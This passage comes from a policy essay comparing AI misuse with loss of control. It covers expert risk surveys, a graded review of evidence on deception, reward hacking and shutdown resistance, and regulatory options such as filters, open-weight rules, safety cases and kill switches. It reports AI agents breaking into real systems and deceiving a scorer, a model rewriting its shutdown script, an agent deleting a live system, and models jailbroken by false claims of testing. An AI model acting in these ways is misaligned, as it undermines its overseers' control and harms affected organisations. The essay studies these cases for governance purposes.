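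For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm that is harder to count, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks, then assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts. The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for the risks closest to misuse, loss of control and the conditions that make them worse.

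| Risk | What it covers | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or failure | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to make or use weapons, including cyber weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | A few groups gaining power and wealth through AI | 18.0% | 11% |
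| Misalignment | AI acting against human goals or values | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Races that lead developers or states to release unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | Rules and oversight that do not keep up with AI | 14–17% | 5–10% |

None of the 24 risks is called loss of control. Misalignment comes closest, but it also covers failures that people can easily correct. One panellist gave the example of a coding agent that deletes a company's database, then imagined the same thing happening to a government's air passenger records.

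Deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks scores about four percentage points higher than misalignment. That difference is small compared with the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, which runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. The two estimates also come from partly different groups, 84 panellists who claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 125 who claimed it in misalignment. Specialists may be particularly worried about their own subject.

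A separate question avoids that problem because every expert saw the full list. They chose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). Misalignment was not in the top five. This is better evidence that experts worry more about misuse in the near term, but it is weak evidence about loss of control after 2030, when AI may be much more capable.

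### A hundred billion dollars or everybody

The definition of catastrophe may also make misuse look worse relative to loss of control. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. Misuse could plausibly reach the new threshold through an increase in familiar kinds of attack, but loss of control would probably have to take a form that nobody has yet seen.

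A costly cyberattack and human extinction count the same if both are above the threshold. Suppose that one in 100 catastrophes from weapons and cyberattacks would be irreversible, compared with one in ten from misalignment. The chance of an irreversible catastrophe would then be 0.21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 1.7% for misalignment, so misalignment would rank above weapons and cyberattacks instead of below them. These shares are invented, and the study did not collect real estimates of them.

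Estimates are much lower under a stricter definition. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, rather than one million, produced estimates of 0.01–0.35% by 2030. The definition explains some of the gap, but the choice of forecasters may also contribute, since specialists often rate extreme outcomes as much more likely than skilled general forecasters do.

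The categories also overlap. If a company in a race released a model that helped terrorists build a weapon, and regulators had failed to stop it, that one disaster could count under four of the table's headings. One panellist put the chance that governance failure causes a catastrophe at 40%, because it leads to races and unsafe releases. Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%, but MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining them this way.

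The averages also hide disagreement, especially about the worst outcomes. Some panellists thought that current AI has no goals of its own. Another expected many narrow systems to cause moderate damage, rather than one superintelligence that is either safe or catastrophic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similarly wide range of opinion on loss of control, which some experts find implausible and others think likely.

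The panel finished in November 2025 and the report appeared in February 2026, both before the July 2026 incidents. Those incidents might lead some experts to raise their estimates for misalignment, since agents attacked real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The incidents might reassure other experts, because the damage was limited and people stopped it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes another panel, in which the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same experts repeatedly. That design is better suited to finding out whether an event has changed their minds.

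### Who should act, and who would suffer

The panel's answers support making frontier developers a main target of regulation. On a five-point scale of responsibility, developers of general-purpose AI had median scores of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Members of the public affected by AI scored only 2 or 3 for most risks. The panel rated them and AI users as the most vulnerable, with median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because competition discourages caution.

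Not every panellist agreed. In a comment on discrimination by AI, one compared AI to a knife and argued that if the law blames manufacturers for stabbings, they will eventually make only blunt knives. The comparison has some force for misuse, where a user chooses to do harm, but it works poorly for unintended loss of control, where the user may have asked for something harmless.

Saeri and colleagues combined three things in one responsibility score: whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and whether it contributes to the harm. A developer could therefore score highly on misalignment because it builds the system and ought to make it safe, even if it does not know how to remove the risk.

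The panel assigned comparatively little responsibility to companies that supply computing power and data, although controls on chips depend on some of them. This is not a strong objection to such controls, because a cloud company may be a convenient place to enforce a rule even if it bears little blame for what its customers build.

With practical safeguards, panellists' estimates of the risk from misalignment fell by almost half, roughly the same proportion as for weapons and cyberattacks. This seems to count against the view that regulation reduces the risk of loss of control less than the risk of misuse. But the study didn't specify the safeguards, so panellists could have imagined better technical methods as well as stricter rules. One panellist who explained their reasoning expected much of the benefit to come from slower AI progress and from governance that forced laboratories to adopt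 basic security. If that is right, control over developers could reduce both dangers, partly by giving researchers more time.

### Grading the evidence for loss of control

An expert's estimate can reflect theory, experiments or a general impression. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) covers only the experiments. It identifies eight properties that could help an AI system escape control and reviews 19 studies of them.

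Three authors graded each study separately and settled differences by majority vote. They asked whether the study measured the property, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. Each answer was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". Evidence with any insufficient grade counted as speculative. Otherwise, mostly cautious grades made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, and mostly reasonable grades made it highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on the study's result. They then combined the judgements on each property and checked how stricter or more generous grading would change them.

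| Property | Studies | Verdict | Range from strict to generous grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception: misleading people to achieve something else | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |
| Agency: planning and acting without help | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
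| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation: learning a wrong goal that worked in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: copying itself without help | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
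| Situational awareness: knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster. In one of the reviewed experiments, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote their own reward without being trained to. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate it. The result is worrying, but the training was artificial, so it does not show how often an ordinary model would do the same.

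No study earned a reasonable grade for whether its results would hold in the real world. For the most dangerous properties, there may be no safe way to get more realistic evidence. Misuse is easier to document, since investigators can study how criminals actually use models. Uuk and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to demand the same standard of evidence for misuse and loss of control. This is reasonable up to a point, but regulators still need to say what would count as evidence against the risk of loss of control, or no result could lower their concern. The review does count some results as evidence against it, including a well-designed study in which models largely failed tests of situational awareness.

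That verdict is probably the most out of date. The review appeared in 2026 but covers only models available up to mid-2025, and newer models have shown more awareness of tests and graders. It also leaves out the July incidents, in which agents broke into real systems, largely to learn how a test scored them. Those incidents are more realistic evidence of agency and reward hacking, but they do not show that the agents were trying to preserve themselves.

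Uuk and colleagues recommend analyzing misuse separately from loss of control, because misuse starts with a person outside the system and loss of control starts inside it. Some tests can still serve both purposes. A model that is good at persuasion could help a fraudster or talk its supervisors out of stopping it. Official bodies also differ in their focus. According to the review, South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the American CAISI concentrates on risks such as weapons and cyberattacks.

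### What an extinction percentage can show

The best-known surveys cover extinction without separating its causes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from October 2023. One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but the average was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures.

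Someone could answer 5% because they fear engineered plagues, a dictator with an AI army, or a system that its well-meaning developers cannot stop. The median answer was 10% for another version of the question, which was limited to catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, even though loss of control cannot be more likely than all the causes of an AI catastrophe combined. Different researchers answered the two versions, but the result suggests that wording can affect such estimates as much as any considered view of the risk.

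Selection bias is a smaller problem here than critics often assume. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the organisation wrote to about 20,000 researchers, did not mention risk in the invitation, and received answers from 15%. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI also had a median of 5%, so committed safety researchers did not produce that figure. But this also means that many answers came from people who had barely considered the question. AI Impacts treats the numbers as rough guesses, useful mainly for showing that concern about extinction is not confined to a small group. It ran the survey again in 2024, but still discusses the 2023 results.

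A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees before a public event at Harvard, and their average answer to a slightly modified version of the general question was 50.5%. Newer AI systems may explain some of the difference, but people who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most AI researchers.

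In *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to be the cause. The scenarios included takeover by a superintelligence, war and deliberate misuse. The researchers disagreed widely, and no scenario was clearly judged the most likely. The survey predates today's AI agents, but estimates for separate scenarios are more useful for comparing dangers than a single estimate of the risk of extinction.

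Personal estimates are harder still to compare. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is his own judgement, not Anthropic's forecast, and Belrose and Pope's 1% is likewise their own. Readers can tell from such numbers how worried a person is, but the person's reasons are more useful for deciding what to do.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 specialists, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding or research for internal use. Their most frequent worries were that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up progress out of public view. Both developments could help an insider seize power, and the second could also leave a well-meaning developer less time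 to notice that it was losing control. The specialists disagreed about remedies, and some explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem.

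## Which rules address misuse?

Someone planning an attack with AI must gain access to a capable model, get it to help, and turn that help into damage using things outside the model, such as laboratory materials or an unpatched computer. Rules against misuse can interrupt the plan at any of these steps. The table lists the main measures, who must carry them out, and what happens to them once anyone can download the model.

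| Measure | Who carries it out | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developer | Users can train the refusals away |
| Filters on requests and answers | Whoever hosts the model | Gone if users run the model themselves |
| Identity checks and tiered access | Developer or host | Gone |
| Monitoring and banning of accounts | Developer or host | Gone |
| Protection of weights against theft | Developer, cloud company, government | Pointless |
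| Limits on releasing weights | Developer or its government | Too late for that model |
| Leaving dangerous information out of training | Developer | Partly works |
| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make DNA | Works |

### Refusals, filters and accounts

In refusal training, the developer rewards a model for declining dangerous requests. Users can often talk the model into complying anyway. In 2025, for example, hackers did this by telling Claude Code that they were testing defences. Developers of closed models therefore add filters, separate programs that check requests and answers. Such safeguards can be crude. According to Astral Codex Ten, Claude Fable used to stop working properly when asked biology questions, though it now handles them slightly better.

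False alarms are common because honest requests greatly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests about computer security are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will stop 99 malicious requests and about 100,000 honest ones.

Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when it tried to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The leading closed models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own hardware, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days.

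Identity checks can reduce false alarms by giving known defenders fuller access. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how Anthropic at first limited its Mythos model to organisations it trusted, so that they could repair their systems, and then developed a weaker version for the public. Anthropic's Glasswing project and OpenAI's Daybreak similarly give selected security firms and researchers access to models that are good at finding flaws.

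Tiered access only works if the developer knows who its users are. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign persons, including those in the United States, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers.

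Monitoring follows an account over time, so it can catch someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces. The developer can then close the account, as Anthropic has done with hundreds of accounts used for cyber misuse. But a banned user may open another account unless the developer also checks identities.

A downloaded copy of a model has none of the protections that a host adds. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI, an outside evaluator, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite its own shutdown script. The model did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. This is misbehaviour by the model rather than misuse, but it suggests how much a hosted model's safety can depend on those guardrails.

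### Keeping the weights in

A thief who copies the weights escapes all of these checks. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would do most to protect AI systems. The respondents gave the top ranking for importance to a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, partly because no single company can match a determined state.

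Technical protections also ranked highly. Confidential computing runs a model inside a sealed-off part of the hardware, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine should not be able to read the weights. A tamper-resistant module would go further by keeping the weights in a device built to resist their extraction. These are mostly plans for future work. Three of the paper's authors also work for Irregular, which sells security services of the kind the paper recommends and was the testing contractor involved in several of the 2026 break-ins. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked its recommendations for bias.

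*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act focuses relatively little on malicious misuse, but that its code of practice for general-purpose AI sets extensive requirements for misuse prevention and cybersecurity. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they are meeting their legal duties.

A developer can also decide not to publish a model's weights. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval before anyone can download a model that has passed review for its online service. The policy has three risk levels for open release, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), a Chinese news report. A model at the top level matches or exceeds leading reference models in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology. DeepSeek will not publish such a model's weights unless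 a documented analysis shows that the remaining risk is safely below a red line.

This is a real restriction, but it has two weaknesses. DeepSeek judges its own models, and the top level depends on how a model compares with other companies' models. If those models improve, a system that was too dangerous to publish could drop to a lower level without becoming any less capable. Lowering the level makes sense if attackers could get the same help elsewhere, but not if the better models are closed and well guarded.

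### Checks on DNA orders

Some of the best places to stop an attack are outside AI. For example, companies that make custom DNA can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Many do this badly or not at all, judging by the 1918 flu study that Amodei cited.

Screening also has to be nearly universal. Even if each of the 38 companies in that study had an independent 1% chance of missing a dangerous order, a buyer who tried them all would have about a 32% chance of getting the order filled by at least one. Companies could lower that chance by warning one another about orders they refuse. Screening rules apply to these companies rather than to frontier developers, and screening works just as well against someone who uses an open-weight model or no AI at all.

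### A trustworthy developer and an obedient system

Most of the other measures rely on a developer or host to keep malicious users from getting a working tool. They suit a strategy of controlling a few actors, because a handful of companies can filter the requests of everyone who uses their models, and a government can check that they do.

But somebody has to be willing to run the filters, and an executive who wants to misuse a model can order staff to switch them off. The system also has to do what its developer wants. Identity checks on users would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, since no user had told them to attack Hugging Face. The cyber filters that OpenAI had switched off might have stopped them, so the same tools can sometimes help against both misuse and loss of control.

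### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, reports that American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models started a public dispute. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others defended open models in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

The main argument for restricting open-weight models is that publication can't be undone. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that removing a model's safeguards can take minutes. He describes how Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, asked a Chinese model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The trial of novices in a laboratory showed that someone with such an answer is still far from producing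 a working virus, but no developer could have blocked the question or closed the account.

The letter's signatories concede that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that closed models also fail, sometimes in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that depending on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and Hugging Face's experience supports this last point.

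The broader argument for open models is that they disperse power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers this the clearest argument for them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Scott Alexander adds on Astral Codex Ten that only open weights can make an AI its user's property, because companies can change or withdraw anything they host. This is a good reason to value open models, but they offer only limited protection against a seizure of power, because their users would still be months behind an insider with exclusive access to an unreleased system.

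Most of the companies involved would profit if their side won. As Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out, Nvidia benefits from every model that needs chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they have. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspect regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter.

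Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. In the company's July statement, Amodei writes that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to stop terrorists and criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He thinks the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

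By contrast, White House officials told leading companies on 4 August that open-weight models would be exempt from the government's new voluntary tests, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation either.

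MacCarthy opposes a general ban but thinks the exemption makes no sense. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Publishing a model's weights does not make it less likely to break into other systems. This seems right, and the argument is even stronger for misuse, because a test before publication is the developer's last chance to decide against publishing.

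### What a ban could still achieve

Banning a model could make new copies harder to find and run, though it would not remove the copies people already have. MacCarthy points out that people usually get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He compares this to gun control, which improves public safety even though some criminals still get guns.

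The comparison works better for very large models, which can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, than for small ones that run on a home computer. A ban may also mostly stop people who would never attempt an attack. Suppose a million people use a model and ten of them would attempt an attack. If a ban stops 990,000 users, including only two of the ten, it cuts use by 99% but attempted attacks by only 20%. The ban would also take the model away from defenders such as Hugging Face.

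Preventing publication would be far more effective, but only the developer or its own government can do that. For most of the best open-weight models, that government is China's. Webster is confident that Beijing could stop these releases and concludes that Beijing has not yet found the risk unacceptable. Chinese officials may also expect the Americans, whose models are more advanced, to run into new dangers first, giving China time to block a release. Webster thinks a cyber catastrophe traced to a Chinese model, or a demonstration that AI can help create a new pathogen, might change their minds.

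Even then, Beijing might prefer other precautions, such as keeping dangerous information out of a model's training data. Nobody can unlock knowledge that a model never acquired, although a skilled user could try to add it by training the model further. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should make developing safer open-weight models a national priority.

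Alexander expects governments to ban open weights only after a first disaster, and he would rather wait than use political capital on a ban now. He thinks hacking might do billions of dollars in damage, but that governments would act long before the internet collapsed. He makes a similar argument about bioterrorism, because AI should make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. His argument is weaker there, as he partly admits. Biological attacks are so rare that AI could reach the thousandfold level before anyone tried one, in which case the first warning might be a pandemic.

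### Strengthening society's defences

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, limiting access is not enough on its own to address misuse. They favour a broad mix of defences and argue that resilience, the most neglected of them, must become central. Resilience means that society can withstand an attack and recover from it, whichever model the attacker used.

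One Percent Rule's *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* summarises a framework by Bernardi and colleagues that divides this work into avoidance, defence and remedy. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance would mean making it harder to use AI for the attack, defence would mean keeping the attack from causing a blackout, and remedy would mean restarting the grid after a blackout.

Software should be a good case for resilience, because defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In July 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days. According to Uren, AI tools probably found them, though nobody had confirmed it.

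But flaws are now found faster than they are fixed. After a model reports a flaw, somebody has to confirm it, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing else, and install it on every affected machine. AI has sped up the search most, while installation still depends on thousands of organisations. If all 442 Linux flaws affected a company that could test and install 20 repairs a day, it would need more than three weeks to finish. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published repairs to learn where the flaws were, so a burst of discoveries may make slow organisations less safe for a time.

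Resilience therefore requires better tools for finding software flaws, money for the people who maintain the software, and faster ways to install their repairs. It also requires preparing for attacks that succeed. In July, after a failed extortion attempt, a hacker wiped Romania's entire land registry and halted the property market. Repairing software flaws might not have helped, because the hacker reportedly logged in with valid credentials. The hacker also wiped the backups, so a copy kept offline could have made recovery much quicker.

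Biological attacks are harder to defend against than hacking. Amodei expects a defence against a weaponised virus to take years even in the best case. Governments therefore have more reason to keep a model's weights private if the model is dangerously good at biology than if it is only good at hacking.

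## Which rules address unintended loss of control?

Most measures against misuse limit what users can do with a model, so they do little about a fault that appears before the model has any users. OpenAI's agents began misbehaving during training, and one of the two models involved in the July break-in was never meant for release.

Models also tend to operate under fewer restrictions inside a company than outside it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and internal systems that may be able to read private code, change experimental code or start training runs. Outside users, researchers and journalists can't observe these systems as they would a public product, so regulators depend on what the developer tells them. An internal model may also change so often that an assessment is out of date within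 a month.

Even a well-meaning developer that wants to find a fault may not know what to look for. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI safety, concludes that current governance frameworks are poorly suited to loss of control. Risk-based rules depend on people foreseeing the harm, and rules that rely on learning from experience depend on people being able to undo it. Laboratory tests also miss faults that appear in everyday work. In December 2025, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage.

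### Testing during training, and safety cases

A test just before release comes late if the model has already worked inside the company for months. A developer can instead test its containment and monitoring before a training run begins, then test the model at intervals during training. The results can lead the developer to change the training. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Anthropic rolled back some of the training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 after finding reward hacking, and froze some of its reinforcement learning environments in April. Anthropic disclosed neither decision until August.

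Testing also has to keep up with development. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want developers to publish two numbers for each new generation of models: how long it took to build, and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents the team had decided in advance. They worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before it has settled questions about the last one. Suppose a company finishes a new generation every four months, and its only review team needs six months for each. After two years, the company will have built six generations and the team will have finished reviewing three. The two numbers would show outsiders whether review is falling behind, but they would not measure safety, since a long review can still be a bad one.

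A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It states what test results are supposed to prove, and without that the results mean little. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have long had to write safety cases. For an AI system, the argument might be that the model cannot cause the harm in question, that controls would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. The first argument is the easiest to support, but it stops working as models become more capable. The last is the hardest, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

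A safety case for OpenAI's July tests would have rested on the claim that agents could not get out of their isolated environment. In a good safety case, developers also state what would prove it wrong. When investigators found in early July that agents had taken control of an internal service, that finding would have disproved the claim, and nobody could have resumed the tests without a new argument. The need for a new argument might not have prevented the break-in, because staff could have offered their repairs as that argument. But an independent reader might have asked why staff believed they had found all the weaknesses.

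### Auditors and supervisors

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require AI developers above a certain size to have a yearly audit of whether they comply with their own published safety framework. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

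The verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to meet that standard, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give the verifier a reason to report problems. But the developer would still choose its own verifier, and a verifier known to be strict may get less work. To limit this, the bill would require verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry and a government watchdog to report on it each year.

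Rosenbacke and colleagues would go further by having outside reviewers paid from a pooled fund, so that no company pays the people who examine it. They cite Enron, whose auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions from the company and approved its accounts before both firms collapsed. They also distinguish an evaluator, who can look and warn, from a supervisor, who can act. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic compared this to bank supervision, but a bank supervisor does not depend on the bank for money, and it can freeze a product or block a dividend if the bank ignores its warnings. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no frontier developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

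People who have the power to stop something do not always use it. The Swiss regulator FINMA had been worried about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### Incident reports and staff who object

California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers signed in September 2025, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's similar RAISE Act, as signed that December, allows 72 hours. Both laws count as incidents some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, unless the deception happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. In the July case, OpenAI's agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer in a test designed to bring out hacking, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this exception applies.

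A short reporting deadline helps only once somebody realises there is something to report. At OpenAI, that took from May until July. Rosenbacke and colleagues think companies should record such delays too. A rule could also require developers to log odd behaviour they cannot yet explain, though this would produce many false alarms. Reports can also help other companies. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found similar break-ins.

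Employees may know about a danger before their company reports it. According to Kwon and Casper, SB 53 protects some employees who become whistleblowers, while the RAISE Act as first signed did not. A federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been in a House committee since May 2025. Such laws help employees who report a danger to the authorities, but don't let them halt a training run.

Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops the whole factory, and nobody may punish them for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want something similar for AI. Somebody whose pay and promotion don't depend on the outcome would challenge each important decision before the company acts on it, and a written record would show whether the company accepted, overruled or ignored the challenge. Only the outside supervisor would see the objectors' names. A written right to talk to outside evaluators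 might also have narrowed the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October.

### A named person with the power to stop

Objections achieve little if nobody has the authority to act on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while that can still change the outcome. They ask every developer to say publicly who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent, and who answers for the decision to go ahead. A proper answer has to include:

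- the name of a person, since a committee cannot be asked afterwards why it said yes in the way that one person can;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect;
- a number that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that somebody has used or tested in front of independent observers, or an admission that nobody has.

They would also give every AI agent a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, so that it stops unless somebody renews it.

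A named decision-maker at OpenAI might also have let the test run continue on 27 June, but would have had to write down why. People who fear blame may refuse every risk, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, even if the decision turned out badly. They admit that the theories behind their proposals do not establish that the proposals would work. Still, a company could publish these names within a week at little cost, without slowing down or revealing how its models work.

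The named person also needs a working way to stop the system. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, then settled their disagreements by rules and by his own judgement. In about 80% of the incidents, nobody stopped the system while it was doing harm. In 632 of those, a stop was possible but something needed for it was missing, usually the legal or institutional authority to order it. In 30 of the 35 such cases involving autonomous systems, however, the technical means to stop the system was missing. This is weak evidence about frontier models, because only six of the 30 involved software agents and most of the others involved vehicles or robots.

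Agents are hard to stop because they run in several places at once. If a company stops the model from answering, instructions that the agent has already sent may still take effect. If the company shuts down the server that runs the agent's program, the program can start again elsewhere. OpenAI wiped its agents' message board in July, and the agents had built another within days of the tests resuming. Perez found no law that provides for stopping an agent in several places at the same time, so a developer would have to plan and rehearse this itself.

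### What the law requires

Only seven of the 40 AI laws, standards and company frameworks that Perez reviewed contain a binding requirement to stop a system or to be able to stop it. The California and New York laws are not among them. The table shows the status of the main laws and bills in early December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Covers internal use? | Who may stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
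| SB 53 (California) | In force | Yes | Gives nobody this power |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Revised version takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes | Gives nobody this power |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force, code voluntary | Probably, but the Act does not say so directly | The European Commission can order a model off the market |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | In a House committee | No | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident |
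| FRONTIER Act (US), as introduced | In a House committee, under revision | Yes | The Secretary of Commerce, for up to 90 days at a time |

The two state laws have nearly the same text. Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. California also receives regular summaries of the developers' own assessments of internal use, but not the underlying data. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that developers have a lot of freedom to decide what these reports contain. The California Legislature (2025) acknowledged the limits of disclosure in SB 53, writing that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

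The European Union has a stronger power. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign the code of practice also promise to hold back or withdraw a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. But the Commission's power concerns whether a model is on the market, so it would not clearly let the Commission shut down a model that runs only inside a company, as OpenAI's research model did.

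### Two bills in Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. It would cover systems that were developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

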